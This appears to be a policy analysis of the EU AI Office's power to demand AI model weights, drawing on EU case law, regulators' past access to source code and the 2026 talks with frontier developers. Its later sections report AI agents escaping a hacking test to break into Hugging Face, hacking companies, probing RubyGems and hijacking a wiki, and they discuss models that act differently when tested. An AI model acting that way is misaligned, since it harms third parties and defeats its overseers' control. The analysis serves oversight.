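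A developer could also argue that the Commission had no right to add weights to the list. SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* describes a case the Commission lost on a similar point. The Commission had used implementing decisions to set the method for calculating fees under the Digital Services Act, but the court held that the method was so essential that it belonged in a delegated act, a different kind of secondary law. The AI Act, however, requires the Commission to use implementing acts for the details of evaluations. Article 92 also introduces source code with the word "including", which suggests that the list of technical means is open.

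### A case the Commission lost

In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled a demand for information because the Commission had not given adequate reasons for it. The Commission suspected cement companies of sharing out markets and coordinating prices. It inspected their premises in 2008 and 2009, sent HeidelbergCement three requests for information and opened formal proceedings in December 2010. In March 2011 it ordered the company to answer a 94-page questionnaire covering ten years of transactions in 12 member states. The Commission's decision described the suspected conduct in two short paragraphs, ending with a reference to "other anti-competitive practices" in cement and related products.

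The General Court criticised this wording but upheld the decision. The Court of Justice annulled it because the stated purpose was too vague for the company or a judge to tell whether the information was necessary. The Commission may be less precise at the start of an investigation, when it knows little, but it had been investigating the cement companies for more than two years.

An access decision that only said the Office wanted weights "to investigate systemic risks" would be vulnerable for the same reason, especially if the Office had already received a lot of documents. The decision would be safer if it named a suspicion, for example that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

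The Commission can usually correct poor reasons by adopting a better-reasoned decision, and a company may gain little from winning. HeidelbergCement won in March 2016, but according to White & Case's *Highest EU court strikes down vague and ambiguous information requests*, the Commission had already closed the cement investigation in July 2015 without a decision against any of the companies.

### Cases the Commission won

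Meta had less success. In 2019 the Commission was investigating how Facebook used data, after a British parliamentary committee published some of the company's internal documents. According to Alessi (2026), in *T-451/20*, Meta answered the first request using search terms it chose itself and produced far fewer documents than the Commission expected. The Commission then ordered a search of 58 people's files. After months of talks, it replaced that order with one covering only three people, backed by a possible penalty of €8 million a day.

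Meta complained that many of the search terms were everyday words that would bring up irrelevant and private documents. The General Court rejected the complaint. The Commission only had to be able to "reasonably suppose", when it made the request, that the information might help it determine whether an infringement had taken place. Courts also presume that the Commission's decisions are valid, so Meta had to produce evidence against them.

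The General Court examined only the search terms that Meta had specifically challenged. If it had found some of them too vague, it would have annulled the order only for those terms. A court could likewise annul a demand for weights but leave in place the demands for API access and source code.

Meta did win protection for sensitive personal documents unrelated to its business. Officials had to examine them in a virtual data room, with an equal number of Meta's lawyers present, before adding the relevant ones to the case file. On-site access to weights could work similarly, although the developer's staff could not watch everything if the Commission wanted to keep its test questions secret.

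Meta has appealed, partly on the ground that the General Court wrongly refused to assess whether the request as a whole was necessary, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024). In February 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an advocate general who gives the Court of Justice independent advice, recommended dismissing the appeal. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026), he thinks the Commission has some discretion in how it investigates, and that a request can be necessary even if it brings in many irrelevant documents. His opinion does not bind the judges, who do not appear to have ruled yet.

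In June 2026 the General Court upheld even more intrusive requests. The Commission had sent them to the French media companies Vivendi and Lagardère while investigating whether Vivendi had taken control of Lagardère too early. Clifford Chance's *EU General Court upholds European Commission sweeping demand for messages in Vivendi* (2026) explains that the requests covered WhatsApp and Signal messages on personal devices that staff had used for business even once. If a conversation contained a keyword, the companies had to hand over all of it for the relevant period. The court acknowledged a serious interference with privacy but dismissed both challenges. Vivendi (2026) said it would appeal.

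On the same day, the General Court annulled the Commission's 2023 designation of Facebook Marketplace as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act because the Commission had not justified it adequately (Euronews, 2026). That decision imposed a legal status, whereas the requests to Meta and Vivendi only gathered evidence. A demand for weights would also gather evidence, so the Commission could expect the more lenient treatment those requests received.

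### Whether the agency's lack of skill would matter

None of these cases settles whether a court would uphold a demand for material the Commission can't understand. The cases involved emails, which officials can read, so the judges had no reason to consider whether the Commission could use the evidence.

A developer could argue that weights the Commission cannot analyse fail the Meta test, which requires the information to be capable of helping the Commission. On that argument, taking the weights would also fail the first part of the proportionality test, because a measure that achieves nothing is not suitable for its aim. The developer could add that a copy creates a risk of theft with no offsetting benefit.

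The Commission would reply that the test concerns the connection between the evidence and the suspicion. If a model may have hidden capabilities, its weights are relevant, whoever examines them. The developer would also have to prove that the Office could not use the weights, which is difficult when the Office can hire outside experts. But the court would consider what the Commission could reasonably suppose when it made the request, so hiring experts after the developer had sued might be too late. The Commission would be safer with a team and a method in place before it adopted the decision.

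The second part of the proportionality test is probably the greater danger for the Commission. If the developer offered on-site access, or an unrestricted version of the model through an API, the Office would have to explain what more it could learn from a copy of the weights. It would struggle to do so if it had nowhere to run the model. A court would therefore probably reject a demand for a copy that the Office could only store, but there is a good chance it would uphold a demand for on-site access by a hired team with a specific question.

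### A demand made to win something else

EU courts can also annul a decision for misuse of powers if objective, relevant and consistent evidence shows that an authority acted solely or mainly for a purpose other than the one it stated, or to avoid a procedure that the treaties prescribe.

Suppose the Office demands a developer's weights, saying it needs them to investigate a systemic risk, but has no plan to examine them. Its real aim is to get the developer to sign the voluntary code of practice, and it offers to drop the demand if the developer signs. A court that saw evidence of this could annul the demand even if the written reasons were flawless.

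The developer would have a harder case if the Office wanted the developer's safety-test logs. Those logs could help with the same investigation, and the Act provides for talks about internal testing before a request for access. Accepting the logs instead of the weights would look less like pursuing a hidden purpose and more like choosing a less onerous measure. Mixed motives would not be enough for a court to annul the demand, provided evaluation remained the main motive.

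The developer might argue that the Office's willingness to settle for less proves it never needed the weights. The Meta judgment is a partial answer, because the General Court gave the Commission credit for deciding to search fewer people's files. But giving up the weights altogether is a bigger concession than narrowing a search, so the Office would need to explain why the logs were enough to answer its question.

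Misuse of powers is difficult to prove. Meta accused the Commission of a "fishing expedition", but the General Court found that Meta was mostly repeating its complaints about poor reasons. Lagardère's unsuccessful case also raised misuse of powers, according to the summary of the General Court of the European Union's *T-1119/23* (2026). A developer would also struggle to find evidence, because the right to see the case file under the European Commission's implementing regulation excludes the Commission's internal documents. The developer would have to rely on a leak, on what officials had told it in negotiations, or on a court order to disclose more.

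The rule against misuse of powers still bars the Office from demanding weights only to trade them for something else, which is the purest version of the leverage argument. To bargain lawfully, the Office needs a genuine plan to use the weights if the talks fail, and that plan would also make its threat more credible.

### Suspension while the case is pending

A demand may be a weak threat if a judge suspends it before the court rules, even if the court would eventually uphold it. Suing the Commission does not automatically suspend its decision, but a judge can suspend it if the challenge looks arguable, the applicant would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and the balance of interests favours suspension.

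Vivendi and Lagardère obtained a partial suspension of an EU information request in June 2024, according to MLex's *Vivendi, Lagardère win partial interim suspension of EU information request, says lower-court* (2024). They argued that they couldn't get their employees' consent to share the data, some of which might be sensitive. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *How to defeat a RFI* (2024) notes that the Commission had already offered to use a virtual data room for sensitive personal documents and to give journalists' sources special protection. The suspension lasted until the judgment two years later. In a dispute over an AI model, the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

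Meta's full suspension lasted only about three months in 2020, and Alessi reports that the company handed over almost a million documents while its application was still pending. The possible daily penalty may have encouraged Meta to cooperate, but Article 101 of the AI Act has no fixed equivalent.

A developer would have a better argument for suspending a demand for a copy of the weights than for suspending most document requests, because the harm from a theft would be irreparable. That argument is weaker against on-site access and weaker still against tests through an API. If a judge suspended only the demand for a copy, the Office could still test the model on site or through an API.

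## What happened when other regulators could demand source code

Regulators have been dealing with companies' source code for more than twenty years. Programmers can read source code, so agencies should find it easier to use than model weights. If agencies have struggled with code, the AI Office will probably struggle more with weights. The five cases below involve Microsoft, American futures traders, Huawei, Volkswagen and X. Officials had a team that read the company's code year after year in only one of these cases.

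### Microsoft

In March 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position. Many offices then relied on work group servers to store shared files and manage printers and log-ins. Rivals' servers worked badly with Windows PCs because Microsoft withheld details of its protocols, the rules machines follow when they exchange data. According to the Court of First Instance (2007), the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to give competitors the protocol specifications. The order did not cover source code. Out-Law News quoted the Commission as explaining that competitors could build compatible products without the Windows code.

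To help it judge the specifications, the Commission appointed a monitoring trustee, a British computer science professor whom Microsoft had suggested, and hired an outside technical adviser, TAEUS. The trustee reported in 2005 that programmers trying to build a real product from the documentation would be unable to proceed. That November the Commission threatened Microsoft with fines of up to €2 million a day, starting on 15 December.

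Microsoft responded in January 2006 by offering to license the relevant Windows Server source code (Microsoft, 2006), which the Commission had not asked for. Its general counsel, Brad Smith, said it was putting "our most valuable intellectual property on the table". The Commission replied that source code could "at best complement" complete and accurate specifications, according to a statement reproduced in Softpedia's *Commission Reviewing MS Response*. Code contains everything a program does, but a competitor needs to know which parts of that behaviour its own product must match. The competitor would have had to work this out from a huge amount of code, and Microsoft might later have accused it of copying.

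In July 2006 the European Commission imposed a penalty of €280.5 million on Microsoft, or €1.5 million a day for 187 days. The Commission relied on advice from the trustee and TAEUS, and raised the possible penalty to €3 million a day from the end of that month (European Commission, *Commission imposes penalty payment of €280.5 million on Microsoft for continued non-compliance*, 2006).

Microsoft said in its *Statement on July 12 Fine Announced by European Commission* (2006) that it had received a clear definition of the requirements only that April, and that more than 300 employees were working on the documentation. The Commission maintained that the requirements had been specific all along and had not changed. Microsoft put far more effort into the documentation once it faced daily fines. Even so, it did not agree to acceptable licence terms until October 2007, after losing in court. In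 2008 the Commission fined it another €899 million for the prices it had charged before that agreement.

If the AI Office asked a developer for complete records of its safety tests, the developer might similarly offer access to the weights instead, knowing that a small team would spend months on them. The Commission refused to accept Microsoft's offer of source code as a substitute because its advisers knew what the specifications were for. The offer also complicates the leverage argument, which assumes that a company will give up almost anything else to protect its most secret material. Microsoft preferred to license its code, for payment and under conditions, and still failed to provide adequate documents.

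The Court of First Instance upheld most of the Commission's 2004 decision but annulled the trustee's right to inspect Microsoft's source code, premises and staff independently of the Commission. It held that the Commission could consult an outside expert and share evidence with them, but could not give a third party its own investigative powers, with no time limit and at Microsoft's expense. The AI Act provides a clearer legal basis for using outside experts because Article 92 expressly lets the Commission appoint them to evaluate models on its behalf. Giving an expert a permanent right to examine a developer's systems could still raise the same objection.

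### American futures traders

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates the American markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. Computer programs place many of the orders, and a faulty or manipulative program can disrupt a market within minutes. In December 2015 the CFTC proposed controls called Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT.

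One clause would have required trading firms to keep their source code, and a record of every change to it, in a repository. The law firm Crow & Cushing explained in Markets Media that the CFTC and the Justice Department could then have inspected the code without a subpoena. CFTC staff would not have needed approval from the agency's commissioners either, according to the law firm Cadwalader (2016). Without the clause, the agency needed a subpoena, which a firm could challenge.

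Trading firms objected that the CFTC could not keep the code safe. In *A “Source” of Serious Concern*, Bill Harts, who led a trade group for these firms, pointed out that even the National Security Agency, with a budget of $10.5 billion, had lost secret documents, while the CFTC's budget was $322 million. He also objected that CFTC staff could take the code off a firm's premises and show it to outside consultants. Harts represented an industry with a lot to lose, but AI developers could say much the same about the AI Office, which has a small staff and relies on contractors.

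It is also doubtful that the CFTC would have learned much from the code. A trading program reacts to prices and to other programs, so someone reading its code can't easily tell what it will do on a chaotic day. The agency already had records of orders and trades, which showed what programs had done. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with manipulation that they said had contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. They built the case largely on order records and Sarao's emails to programmers, without the routine access to source code that Regulation AT would have provided.

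The CFTC scaled back its proposal in November 2016. Under the revised version, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), staff would have needed a subpoena or a "special call" (a formal demand for information) to obtain source code, and the commissioners would have had to vote on each one. According to Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016), the commissioners approved the revision 2-1, and the agency could still have obtained code as part of its routine market surveillance.

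Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo was not satisfied. His *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) called the original proposal well-meaning but repeated a warning that the "now notorious" repository requirement undid any public good it might achieve. The chairman, Timothy Massad, thought special calls gave the CFTC the same tools it already had for traders who did not use algorithms. But Mondaq's *CFTC Approves Supplemental Proposal for Proposed Regulation AT* reports that the two appeared to agree on limiting where staff could review code and how long they could keep access to it. Those limits would have brought the proposal closer to on-site access.

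Neither version became law. The proposal stalled after Giancarlo became chairman in 2017, and the CFTC withdrew both versions in June 2020 under the next chairman. It later adopted broad principles that require exchanges to guard against disruption from electronic trading but give the agency no new access to source code.

The firms conceded nothing. The CFTC had asked for access to every algorithmic trader's code, including firms it had no reason to suspect, which gave the whole industry a reason to fight. The dispute may also have prevented the agency from adopting the less controversial risk controls in the same proposal. A change of government probably mattered at least as much, though, since the new leadership favoured lighter regulation. The AI Office starts from a stronger position because its access power is already law, so its opponents can only try to stop it from using the power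 or persuade legislators to repeal it.

### Huawei

British operators bought a lot of telephone and internet network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and officials worried that the Chinese state might use it to spy on or disable the networks. According to Fortune (2019), Huawei agreed in 2010 to set up a laboratory in Britain, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, to address these concerns. Huawei agreed because it wanted to keep selling to British operators.

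At the centre in Banbury, several dozen staff with high-level security clearance read Huawei's source code and looked for weaknesses in its equipment. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, directed its work. A separate oversight board reported to the government every year. Of the five cases, this one had the smallest capacity gap.

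The centre still had trouble confirming that it was reading the right code. A process called a build turns source code into the machine instructions that a computer runs. If the same source code always produces identical instructions, an inspector can repeat the build and compare the result with the software in use. Huawei's builds were so inconsistent that for years the centre could not do this reliably. A regulator studying an AI model's weights would face a similar problem if it could not tell whether the developer's servers were running the same weights.

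In March 2019 the oversight board reported that the centre had found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), called this the most detailed public statement of such concerns by any national government. The board did not think the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state, which had been the main public fear. But Fortune notes that an attacker who exploited them could have stopped networks from working.

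Huawei had by then promised $2 billion to improve its software. Capacity Media's *Huawei’s 2bn software programme not enough to ensure security, says UK* reports that the board still offered "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks of the equipment already in its networks. The board also expected difficulty with future products until Huawei fixed the underlying defects.

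A year later, the board had still seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete the programme, according to Converge Digest's account of the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. The number of vulnerabilities found had risen significantly since 2018, although this may partly reflect better searching. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* adds that in 2019 Huawei had broken its own rules for secure coding, which probably led to a vulnerability of national significance. Engineers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

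In July 2020 the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei equipment for 5G mobile networks after the end of that year, and told them to remove what they had by 2027. It acted mainly because new American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chips, and British officials doubted they could vouch for equipment made with replacement chips.

Reading the code gave officials detailed, credible evidence that they could not easily have got from Huawei's own reports. It also led Huawei to promise a large sum of money. But Huawei had a commercial reason to cooperate, and it still had not fixed the software when the ban came. An AI Office that could interpret weights perfectly might likewise learn that a developer's safety work was poor without being able to improve it.

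### Volkswagen

Nobody demanded source code before the Volkswagen scandal came to light, even though the company had hidden its wrongdoing in software. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from September 2015, alleges that diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 contained software to get round pollution limits. The software recognised when a car was undergoing an official emissions test and turned its pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

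American carmakers and importers must describe any such software when they apply to sell a new model. Volkswagen left it out, much as the hypothetical AI developer leaves out its tenth test result. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could demand further information, but it did not know there was undisclosed software to ask about.

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, found that Volkswagen cars had much higher emissions on the road than in the official tests. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, these findings led the EPA and its Californian counterpart to investigate. Over the following year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that did little to reduce emissions.

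The agencies then used their power to block sales, which was unrelated to code. Carmakers need a certificate to sell a new model in the United States, and the agencies made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the emissions. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted to the software only then, in September 2015. The agencies did not have to prove how the software worked, because Volkswagen had to give a satisfactory explanation or lose its sales of the new models.

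Access to the code would have added little before the road tests, because inspectors would have had to search every manufacturer's engine software for a trick they did not know existed and that Volkswagen had not labelled as one. Once the tests had raised suspicion, the code could have shortened the year Volkswagen spent making excuses. In 2017 the security researcher Moritz Contag and colleagues published an analysis of Volkswagen's engine software that showed how it compared a car's progress with the pattern of a standard test. But they knew what to look for, and they worked from copies of the software that ran in the cars, so they did not depend on Volkswagen to supply a genuine copy.

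The EPA responded by changing its tests. A week after its notice, it announced that it would routinely screen vehicles for such software, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. It told manufacturers that it might test cars under ordinary driving conditions, which software could less easily recognise as a test. By November it had accused Volkswagen of using similar software in larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit.

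### X

The Digital Services Act lets the Commission order a large online platform to explain its algorithms and provide access to them. In December 2023 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X, which partly concerned X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. X must assess and reduce the risks that this system creates, such as the spread of illegal content.

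Earlier that year the company, then called Twitter, had published much of its recommendation code, but not the weights of the models that ranked posts. The code showed that the system tried to predict whether a user would like or reply to a post, but outsiders could not tell from it which posts the system would favour, because that depended on the weights. The recommender is therefore the closest of the five cases to an AI developer's model.

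On 17 January 2025 the Commission made three demands of X, according to EU Reporter's *Commission addresses additional investigatory measures to X in the ongoing proceedings*. X had to hand over internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to it by mid-February, preserve documents about any changes it made during 2025, and give officials access to some of its commercial APIs. The Commission wanted API access to examine directly how X moderated content and how accounts spread their posts. It did not publicly demand source code or weights.

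Nearly two years later, the Commission has announced no finding on the recommender. Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, told the European Parliament that findings in open investigations stay confidential, so X may have conceded more than the public knows. In January 2026 the Commission extended the investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, an AI model from the same group of companies, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Much of what officials learned in 2025 may therefore describe software that X no longer uses, although the order to preserve documents should help them trace the change.

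X has made concessions on other subjects. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertisement archive and researchers' access to public data. X then had 90 working days to fix the infringements concerning advertisements and researchers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan in which X promised a better archive, free access to public data for eligible researchers, and an independent audit of the changes. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that the Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient.

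X is still fighting the fine in court. In September 2026 the American government asked to join the case on X's side, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026) reported that the EU said it was "ready to defend" the fine. An AI developer facing a demand for its weights might expect similar help from the American government.

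Officials did not need access to code to discover the most serious problem on X either. In late 2025 and early 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including at least 23,000 of children. The images circulated on the platform, so anyone could see that its safeguards had failed. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a separate investigation into whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, which officials could have noticed by reading them.

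The Commission has made more visible progress with TikTok's recommender. In November 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's feed draws users into long runs of videos about subjects such as sadness and body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials spent two and a half years building their testing methods. For this case they studied about 20,000 videos, along with files and data from TikTok, and consulted specialists in mental health and system design. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". TikTok can still contest the findings, but the Commission evidently thinks it can prove a case about a trained system from documents and behavioural tests.

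### Which lever worked

| Case | What officials sought | Could they analyse the code? | What the firm conceded | What exposed the problem | What moved the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Protocol specifications | Probably, with outside experts | Code licences, then better documentation and terms | Expert review of the documentation | Daily fines and defeat in court |
| Futures traders | Source code, at first without a subpoena | Doubtful | Nothing | No specific wrongdoing at issue | Nothing |
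| Huawei | Source code, by agreement | Yes | A promise to spend $2 billion | Reading the code | Fear of losing the British market |
| Volkswagen | An explanation of its emissions | They did not rely on it | An admission | Road tests | Refusal to approve new models |
| X | Documents, preserved records and API access | Unknown | Changes to its advertising archive and researchers' access | No public finding on the recommender | A fine for other breaches |

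On this evidence, firms made concessions when they stood to lose money or the right to sell. The prospect of an agency taking their code did not clearly win a concession in any of the five cases. The Huawei case is the best example of useful code access, but Huawei accepted inspection to keep its British customers, and the centre had the staff to use what it received. This supports the view that the AI Office's leverage comes mainly from its power to fine developers and restrict their sales.

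The cases are weaker evidence against deterrence. The five are not a representative sample, since they are well known because something went wrong or because the companies fought in public. If the possibility of a code inspection has deterred other firms from cheating, those firms would not appear among such cases. The Volkswagen case doesn't show whether inspection powers deter cheating either, because the company's engineers had little reason to expect that anyone would read their software.

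## What the dealings with frontier AI developers show so far

In 2026 the EU spent about five months seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The AI Office's access power took effect on 2 August, and on 10 September the Commission confirmed that an EU agency was testing the model. Despite the timing, it is unclear whether the power led to the testing, because several other things changed in the same months and the EU did not get the kind of access that the AI Act provides for.

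### Five months of talks over Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that a preview version had identified thousands of software vulnerabilities and that Anthropic gave it to only about 200 organisations, including the US government. EU officials wanted access too, because a model that finds such flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

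LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, appeared before a parliamentary committee on 6 May and confirmed that the Office had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained access. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the Office's enforcement powers began in August.

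OpenAI then offered the Commission access on its own initiative. Landauro reported for Reuters on 11 May that the Commission had welcomed the offer and had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access. By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access, according to Pisonero Hernández, and Virkkunen was telling the Parliament that access to models would become mandatory in August "where necessary".

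Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Constantin describes an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals on national-security grounds. The order cut off ENISA, but some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview. ENISA had probably not started using the model, since Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) describes the September access as fulfilling a promise made three months earlier.

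The restrictions did not last long. Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) was published on 27 June, and Lawfare dates the models' return to 1 July. ENISA waited another ten weeks for access. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the delay at five months, while Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts it at three, starting when Mythos 5 was released to selected partners.

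### What ENISA received

The Commission announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, but did not say how. ENISA almost certainly sends requests to a model that runs on Anthropic's servers. Neither side has announced any access to weights or source code, and according to Nieuws.nl, the two sides had spent months negotiating how much ENISA could use the model. Anthropic can easily limit the use of a service it runs, but would struggle to do so if ENISA held the weights.

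The access also went to ENISA, which helps Europe defend its networks but does not enforce the AI Act. The Commission has not announced that it appointed ENISA to evaluate the model under Article 92. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen promised a secure platform by the end of 2026 for testing how critical sectors such as energy and health could safely use AI for cybersecurity. Checking whether Anthropic had properly assessed Mythos's risks is a different task, although the same tests might help with both.

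Anthropic also withheld its newest version, Mythos 5.1. If an Article 92 decision had covered that version, refusing access could have led to a fine. The arrangement therefore looks like a voluntary agreement whose terms Anthropic helped set.

### Why Anthropic agreed

The timing is some evidence that the law prompted Anthropic's offer. The company had not discussed access by 11 May, and it made the offer within weeks of Regnier's public reference to the August powers. A company that expects an official to demand something in August may prefer to offer it in June, when it can still negotiate the terms. Mnookin and Kornhauser's account of bargaining in the shadow of the law predicts this kind of early settlement.

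The details fit this explanation less well. If Anthropic was mainly trying to avoid a formal demand, it would have had more reason to satisfy the AI Office, which could make one, than ENISA, which could not. Anthropic also held out over the extent of ENISA's use for more than five weeks after the power took effect, and still withheld Mythos 5.1. The Commission apparently did not think the matter worth a formal decision.

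The US order explains part of the delay but not the offer, which came before it. If the restrictions on foreign customers ended with the rest on 1 July, they account for less than three weeks of the three months between Anthropic's promise and ENISA's access. They may have lasted somewhat longer, since the first clearance in June covered only American organisations. ENISA could not get access until the restrictions were lifted and negotiations had finished.

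A desire for commercial goodwill explains the offer at least as well as the law does. OpenAI had already volunteered access and been publicly thanked, which made Anthropic look uncooperative. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA had received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before it received Mythos 5. OpenAI faced the same August deadline, so the law may still have influenced its offer. But Regnier's pressure that spring was on Anthropic, and OpenAI had its own reasons to move first, such as promoting its models to European governments as tools for defence.

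Most likely, competition from OpenAI and the approach of August together led Anthropic to make its offer, the US order interrupted it, and bargaining over terms took up the rest of the time. There is no sign that Anthropic made the offer to protect its weights. Officials are not known to have mentioned weights in the Mythos talks, and the implementing regulation that named weights did not appear until July, after the offer.

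### The first formal requests

On 24 August the AI Office used its new powers for the first time. It sent developers a "Simple request for information", which Mätzler notes was less simple than its title suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office wanted to know:

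- how developers protect their models, both online and in their buildings, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal them;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

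These questions suit a small office, whose staff can compare written answers from several developers and ask for more detail where one says less than the others. The question about theft suggests that officials know how dangerous a stolen model could be, which would make them more reluctant to hold a copy themselves. The question about outside evaluators could give the Office a practical benchmark. A developer that already lets a contractor test a version without safeguards will find it hard to argue that giving the Office the same access is disproportionate.

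The word "simple" probably has a legal meaning. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine if it doesn't reply. The Commission uses a similar sequence in competition cases. The Commission therefore began almost at the bottom of Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. This resembles the bargain in which cooperative companies face fewer formal demands, but it did not last for OpenAI and Anthropic.

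### Whether the EU knew about the Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had tampered with the public models. OpenAI disclosed its models' role the following week.

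There are two accounts of how the EU found out. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from "a company blog post". But *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests.

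The official's account is better supported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) also says that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office, and Euractiv reached the same conclusion in September. Benifei may have been describing how the Parliament found out, since the Commission had no duty to pass on a confidential report. "Before they became public" probably refers to OpenAI's own announcement, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it. The EU was therefore notified, though perhaps only after Hugging Face's announcement.

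This was a weak test of OpenAI's honesty, because the company had to assume that investigators might trace the attack. The European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently and reported it to law enforcement before either company knew the source. The Alliance, which represents small technology firms, argues that a report from the company at fault is no substitute for verification by an authority.

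Two less visible incidents offer a better test. In May, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and, according to independent researchers, tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed an incident report with the AI Office by 18 September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Act requires reports only of "serious" incidents and doesn't make clear what counts as serious, so OpenAI may have had an arguable reason not to report this one.

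In the other case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites on-the-record confirmation from Regnier that OpenAI reported the incident. This is stronger evidence than Euractiv's claim that OpenAI didn't report this case either. Regnier would not say when OpenAI sent the report, but it may have been late, since the incident happened in the spring and OpenAI confirmed it publicly only on 5 September.

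These cases are some evidence against the view that the access power deters incomplete reporting. OpenAI reported the breach that others had already found, but outsiders had to expose the RubyGems incident, and no report followed in the week after that. The evidence is weaker because all three incidents began before the Office could impose fines, though OpenAI could still have reported RubyGems after 2 August. Access to the weights would not have helped officials find any of the incidents, because the evidence was in the developer's logs and on the victims' servers.

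### The threat of a recall

On 11 September, the day the RubyGems researchers published their findings, Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports Regnier as saying that the Commission could evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

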